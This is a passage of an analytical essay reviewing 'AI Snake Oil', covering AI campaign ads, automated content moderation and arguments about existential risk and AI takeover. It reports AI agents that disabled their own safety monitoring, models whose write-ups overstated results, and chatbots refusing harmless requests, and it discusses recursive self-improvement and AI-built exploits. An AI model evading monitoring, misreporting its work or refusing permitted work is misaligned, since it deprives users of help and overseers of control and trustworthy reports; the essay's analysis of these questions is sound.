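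The amount of AI-made political material has since grown greatly. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* reports that spending for the November 2026 midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies about $60,000 for all of 2024. Some of the ads only used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

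Spending doesn't measure deception or show that the ads changed anyone's vote. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that campaigns lied before they had AI. But a conclusion based on 78 examples from 2024 needs testing again now that campaigns use the technology routinely. Campaigns also call for different remedies. Kapoor's objection to watermarks is about attackers who want to hide, whereas a campaign that buys advertising can be identified and punished for breaking a disclosure law. Their diagnosis may have been right for 2024, but it doesn't cover campaign ads made with AI very well.

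Better models also don't resolve two of the book's other complaints. One is that companies built generative AI on the work of artists and writers without paying them. This complaint grows stronger as image generators improve, because they become better substitutes for the illustrators whose pictures they were trained on. The other is the low pay and bad conditions of the people who label data. Publishers Weekly thought this part largely repeated other books, which may be true but doesn't refute the complaint. Collins reports that Narayanan and Kapoor look to labour regulation for a solution, but data-labelling firms can move when one country raises its standards.

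### How platforms automate moderation

When members of the US Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about hate speech, terrorism and fake news on Facebook, he kept answering that AI would take care of it. Platforms were already using two main kinds of tool. Fingerprint matching turns known images and videos into short codes and looks for uploads with similar codes. It can recognise cropped or compressed copies, but it can't find anything that hasn't already been fingerprinted. A learned classifier, trained on posts that human moderators have already judged, scores each new post, and the platform removes posts that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also removes more innocent posts.

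Narayanan and Kapoor think AI moderation tools are already very good at tasks like finding nudity or a particular hate symbol. Kapoor points out that social media would be useless without working spam filters. They also expect AI to take over much of the gruelling work now done by tens of thousands of moderators, many of them in poor countries. But they deny that better AI alone will solve the platforms' problems. Chapter 6 gives seven reasons for this, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*.

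The most important of the seven is the difficulty of deciding what to allow. Narayanan says he learned this from a case in Tarleton Gillespie's book on moderation. In about 2016 Facebook took down the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Facebook's policy staff had already discussed this very photograph, decided to ban it despite its historical importance, and put it in the training materials for moderators. Many people, including Narayanan, had assumed that the removal was a mistake by a moderator or a classifier that detected nudity without accounting for the historical context. Facebook reversed its decision after the outcry. A classifier that applied Facebook's policy perfectly would have removed the picture before the reversal and left it up afterwards.

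### What language models change

Language models can replace or assist the older classifiers, and companies were already selling them for this purpose in 2024. Instead of having to learn a rule from thousands of labelled examples, as a classifier does, a language model can take the written rule as input, together with the post and the conversation around it, and generate a reason for its decision. This helps to varying degrees with several of the seven shortcomings.

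Generative AI helps most with content moderation's reliance on past data. Older classifiers go wrong when a new insult or a new kind of scam appears, because nobody has labelled any examples yet. With a language model, the platform can change the written instructions and apply them the same day. Somebody still has to notice that the rules need changing, and Narayanan argues for keeping people on the front line because they are the ones who see the new grey areas.

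More intelligent models would only partly solve the problem of missing context. *A sneak peek into the book*, a 2022 outline of AI Snake Oil, describes a father who photographed his toddler's infected genitals for a doctor. Google's software mistook the picture for child abuse imagery. Google reported him to the police and closed his account, and he lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. A better model might have recognised the photograph as medical. But the strongest evidence was the father's exchange with the doctor, and a company can use such evidence only by reading more of its customers' private messages, which some users would find worse than the errors.

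The book's section on culture covers Facebook's failures in Myanmar, where hate speech against the Rohingya minority spread on the platform. A summary of the book mentions poor machine translation and a shortage of training data for many languages, and better models can help with both problems. It also mentions that Facebook had received repeated warnings, and better translation does not make a company act on warnings it has already received.

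Users and moderators keep adapting to each other. Members of online eating disorder communities invented slang to get past the filters, and Hendrix recalls how protesters against the Shanghai lockdown got around even the Chinese censors. A language model can often infer an unfamiliar word's meaning from context, which makes crude disguises less effective. Users can respond by inventing subtler ones and testing them on a chatbot first.

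Errors can be fatal when a platform tries to detect that a user is about to harm themselves. The arithmetic is similar to that of sepsis alerts. If one post in 10,000 comes from someone in immediate danger and a model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case. A more accurate model improves that ratio, but the platform still has to decide how to respond to an alarm, and sending the police to the wrong home can do serious harm.

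The sixth shortcoming is regulation, which the book illustrates with copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, a platform can avoid liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material when the copyright owner complains. YouTube built a fingerprint-matching system called Content ID to find copyrighted material in uploaded videos. Narayanan says that YouTube is much more responsive to copyright holders than to ordinary users whose legitimate videos are flagged. This is to be expected, because leaving a video up can lead to a lawsuit, while wrongly removing one usually carries no penalty. Better matching doesn't change those incentives. It can establish that a film clip appears in a review, but not whether the reviewer was legally entitled to use it.

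Narayanan fears that other laws will push platforms towards the same excessive caution. He notes that chatbots were already refusing harmless requests because they contained the word "bomb", though no law required it. A language model told to avoid all legal risk could censor very strictly, and a more capable one would miss less.

In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, estimated in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two of every ten posts it removed might have been removed by mistake. It said it had begun using language models to give a second opinion on some posts before acting. It also loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender, so some posts that it had correctly removed in December under the old rules were now allowed. The second opinions were meant to reduce mistakes in applying whatever rules Meta had. Critics of the new rules objected to Meta's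 values, so a more accurate model could not have satisfied them.

Narayanan and Kapoor overstate this point in their outline when they write that AI "does not and cannot have a role" in the hard part of moderation. A language model can help make policy by drafting a rule, applying it to last month's posts and showing the staff which ones would disappear. By 2024 Kapoor was more careful, saying that people would stay involved in setting the boundaries "at least for the foreseeable future". Narayanan also wants people to hear appeals however accurate the software becomes, because someone who has been wrongly censored deserves a hearing. But a user whose shop depends on its Facebook page may prefer a correct automated decision within a minute to waiting three weeks for a sympathetic person.

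The chapter's criticism of the platforms has held up best. As Boulter explains, recommendation algorithms tend to promote posts that come close to breaking the rules, because people engage with them. Moderation algorithms try to suppress the same sort of material. Better moderation would catch more posts that break the rules, but the platform would still reward people for getting as close to breaking them as they can.

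## The argument that AI is not an existential threat

Chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil* is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. In the usual argument for worrying about it, a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the book defines as AI that does most economically relevant tasks as well as any human. The company uses it for AI research, and it soon produces a far more capable system. That system pursues goals its makers never intended, and nobody can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI a "serious long-term possibility" but dispute nearly all the later steps in the argument.

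In *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published in Understanding AI a month after the book came out, the journalist Timothy B. Lee called the chapter his favourite part of the book. Furman, who disliked much of the rest, called it "masterful" in his Goodreads review. But Collins finds the arguments about existential risk "less-developed" and weaker than the critique of business practice, though he adds that Narayanan and Kapoor have developed them a lot since. Paul Ohm likewise wrote in Jotwell that the main ideas of their later essays appear in the chapter only "in inchoate form".

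### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "don't think AI can be separated into 'general' and 'not general'." They picture the history of computing as a ladder of generality, where each rung makes machines more flexible and reduces the work of setting up a new task. The bottom rung is hardware that does a single job, such as tabulating a census. General-purpose computers let people write a new program instead of building a new machine. Machine learning let them assemble a dataset and choose a learning algorithm instead of writing the program. Pretrained language models removed the need to gather data for every task, and once developers had tuned these models to follow instructions, users could describe what they wanted in plain English.

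Narayanan and Kapoor say that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet", but also that they don't know what the next step will be or how many remain. It is hard to see how they can know how high up we are without knowing how many steps are left. Perhaps they only meant that the AI of 2024 could not do most people's jobs, which was true. But we can infer little from that about how soon the next steps will come. The early steps were decades apart, while instruction-tuned models followed the first large pretrained ones within a few years.

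The advances in coding and mathematics since then make the remark harder to defend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If evaluators struggle to measure how capable the models are, nobody should be very confident about how much of the ladder is left. More general models aren't necessarily more dangerous, though, since a model could be near the top of the ladder and still do what people ask.

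### AI that helps to build AI

Many people who fear AGI expect recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that programmers have been automating their own work for decades. They once wrote programs in binary code, until compilers let them use more readable languages. Cloud computing later cut the time to set up a server from hours to a few clicks. Generative AI, they write, "pushes this one step further" by turning English into code. Lee adds that Meta used older versions of its Llama models to generate training data for a newer one. He suspects that by the time anyone builds AGI, AI research may be so automated that AGI can't speed it up much more.

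The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within about a decade, accepts that there will be no sudden break. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares exponential growth to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Progress can therefore be gradual and still too fast for anyone to react. Compilers are also a doubtful precedent for AI, because a compiler saves a programmer time but the programmer still decides what to write. If AI could make those decisions too, the number of researchers would depend on the supply of chips rather than people.

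*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and another achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique, so it isn't clear how much they invented.

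In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report a similar failure. They asked whether AI agents could do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. The paper describes a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks like this and tasks where success is easy to check.

Even so, AI seems to be speeding up research a great deal. In November 2026 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, changed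 their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's estimate of the speed-up. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Before the estimate, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50%.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A laboratory may move twice as fast because agents write its code and run its experiments overnight, while people still come up with most of the good ideas. The acceleration could then level off once a shortage of ideas limits progress, or continue if ideas matter less than the number of experiments. Neither result can settle this, because Epoch AI tested the invention of a single technique and METR studied a single company. The findings also don't show whether faster research would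 produce dangerous systems, although it would leave less time to find out.

Narayanan now treats the question as more open than he and Kapoor did in the book. In a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended his view of AI as holding "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He added that he wasn't particularly losing sleep over it. That is sensible, but it is a retreat from using the history of compilers as a reason not to expect such a discontinuity.

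### Learning from the real world

Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI will run short of things it can learn from text. "Most human knowledge is tacit and cannot be codified," they write, and some of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people, from drug trials to tax policy. They give the example of self-driving cars. Many companies had working prototypes by the late 2010s, but progress then slowed because the cars had to learn about rare situations by encountering them on real roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how progress can be delayed because developers have to wait for the data and because people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the system's bugs.

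Waymo's record since then fits this well. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But they were still meeting situations they couldn't handle. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways, because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

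The AI Futures Project draws a different lesson from driving. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If people need so little practice, the real world doesn't force learning to be slow, and a future AI that learned as efficiently from its data could learn just as quickly. Teenagers do have sixteen years' experience of roads, weather and other people, but most of that experience has nothing to do with driving, which suggests that general knowledge can replace a lot of practice. For example, someone who had never seen a police car hold back traffic would probably still know not to drive around it.

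A bigger weakness of the premise is that it applies least to the abilities that most worry people. An AI can practise programming, hacking and much of AI research inside a computer, where mistakes do little harm and thousands of attempts can run at once. Waymo's difficulties are a good reason to doubt that AI will be running hospitals or building sites by itself next year, but they don't suggest that it will be slow to learn how to break into computers.

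### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor reject a comparison often made by those who expect an AI takeover, that people facing superintelligence would be like chimpanzees facing people. They argue that humans are powerful "not primarily because of our brains but because of our technology", and that prehistoric people, with much the same brains, could do little more to their surroundings than animals could. Because AI is part of our technology, they see no reason to think an AI acting alone will ever be "more capable than people acting with the help of AI".

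*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, calls this "approximately true by construction", because if the comparison is always with people plus AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. The essay uses chess as a counterexample. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and for years he maintained that such a team could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013 the human added nothing to the team. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because speed matters so much in it, and that in areas such as forecasting elections people are already close to the limit of what can be achieved. Against this, the essay cites the prediction of protein structures, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

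Even where people do add something, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the AI on the human side can be trusted. If a company's AI agents are working against it, giving the company more of the same agents does not help.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Later that month, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

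These cases show that agents sometimes act against their makers' wishes during ordinary work, but not that any agent wanted power or could have kept it. People also discovered what the agents did, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the published cases are only the ones somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them how often such behavior goes undetected.

OpenAI's cases do weaken two other arguments in the chapter. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that research on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, was "inherently limited" while superintelligent agents were hypothetical. Such agents are still hypothetical, but researchers now have plenty of real misbehaviour to study. The chapter also answers a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips converts the whole world into them. In Furman's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor contend that such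 an AI "couldn't exist without human-like understanding", presumably because an AI capable of taking over the world would realise that nobody wanted this. It might well realise this, but the worry is that it wouldn't care, just as an employee can understand a company's rules perfectly and still break them. OpenAI's cases don't show whether the agents misunderstood their instructions or disregarded them.

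### Attack and defence

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that criminals can use powerful AI, but so can their targets. Hackers have long had software that finds bugs faster than a person could, and companies run the same kind of software on their products before release. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, on balance, AI for finding flaws "has improved security, not worsened it".

In October 2026 this belief faced a serious test. PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, had two critical flaws. Security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to strike before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited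 access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation.

So the defenders used AI to find the flaws first, and seem to have avoided the worst. But it was a closer call than the book's account would suggest, because finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the patch. The patch can even help attackers, who can study what it changes to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that a freely downloadable model did this with the Firefox browser, using patches that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions at a cost of about $1,000 each.

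The argument about defence therefore depends on the argument about gradual progress. If attackers and defenders both become ten times faster but users take as long as ever to install updates, the attackers gain. The PHP episode is also a poor model for catastrophes outside computing. Maintainers can write a patch in days and send it everywhere at no cost, whereas a vaccine against a new virus takes far longer to make and distribute. A defence that works 99 times out of 100 is excellent for protecting websites, but not for stopping attacks that could kill most of humanity.

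### Specific threats or a ban

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a global ban on powerful AI and want governments to defend against specific dangers. They accept that AI might make it easier to create a virus that causes a pandemic. But "it's already possible to create such viruses in the lab", they write, and they consider it plausible that Covid escaped from one. Better laboratory security and controls on the materials needed to engineer viruses would protect people whether the threat came from an AI, a terrorist or a careless technician. Lee would also keep the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet.

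These measures are hard to object to, and the AI Futures Project mostly doesn't, but its forecasters doubt they would be enough. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop anyone except Mossad, which nothing will stop. They think a hostile superintelligence would likewise find whichever route nobody had thought to guard, so the only good plan is not to create one that wants to harm us.

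This reply assumes that superintelligence is coming, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. But it is right that their policy, which relies on a list of specific threats, can't address threats nobody has thought of. Securing the world's laboratories also takes years, so even a government that agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about viruses might want to slow AI down until that work is done. A few years without an AI-made pandemic would be weak evidence for either side, since the argument is about a catastrophe that may need to happen only once.

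### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the chapter into a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and the spread of those products through the economy. In Ohm's example, a better language model is an invention and a legal research tool that uses it is a product, but the tool won't make much difference until law firms change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic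 risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor base one of their arguments for slow adoption on the book's work on predictive AI. Courts, insurers and hospitals mostly still use decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models are hard to test for safety. The AI Futures Project replies that they are looking at "the most conservative actors". Doctors began using ChatGPT while hospital committees were still deliberating over sepsis software, and in one survey the forecasters cite, 76% of doctors were consulting it on clinical decisions. More importantly, the forecasters' disaster scenario begins inside the AI companies, which have few regulations to satisfy and adopt their own models at once. This seems right to me as far as existential risk is concerned.

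Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and law firms is a good reason to expect employment to change gradually, but it does little to protect against a danger that starts in a laboratory.

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects from the opposite direction. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) thinks people who predict doom vastly exaggerate what AI can do. But she also rejects the word "normal", because it makes AI sound like the latest stage of inevitable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America while engineers presented it as neutral science. She asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and suggests that society may have got used to the false claims.

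That last suggestion is unfair, since the book had already distinguished AI that works from AI that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. Her question about power is harder to dismiss, and Ohm, who likes the essay much more than she does, raises it too. He would have preferred less about resilience and more about how AI strengthens people who are already too powerful. He notes that Narayanan and Kapoor end the book by refusing to leave AI's future to "the people currently in charge", but that their later essays are less fervent and propose milder measures, such as research funding and early warning systems.
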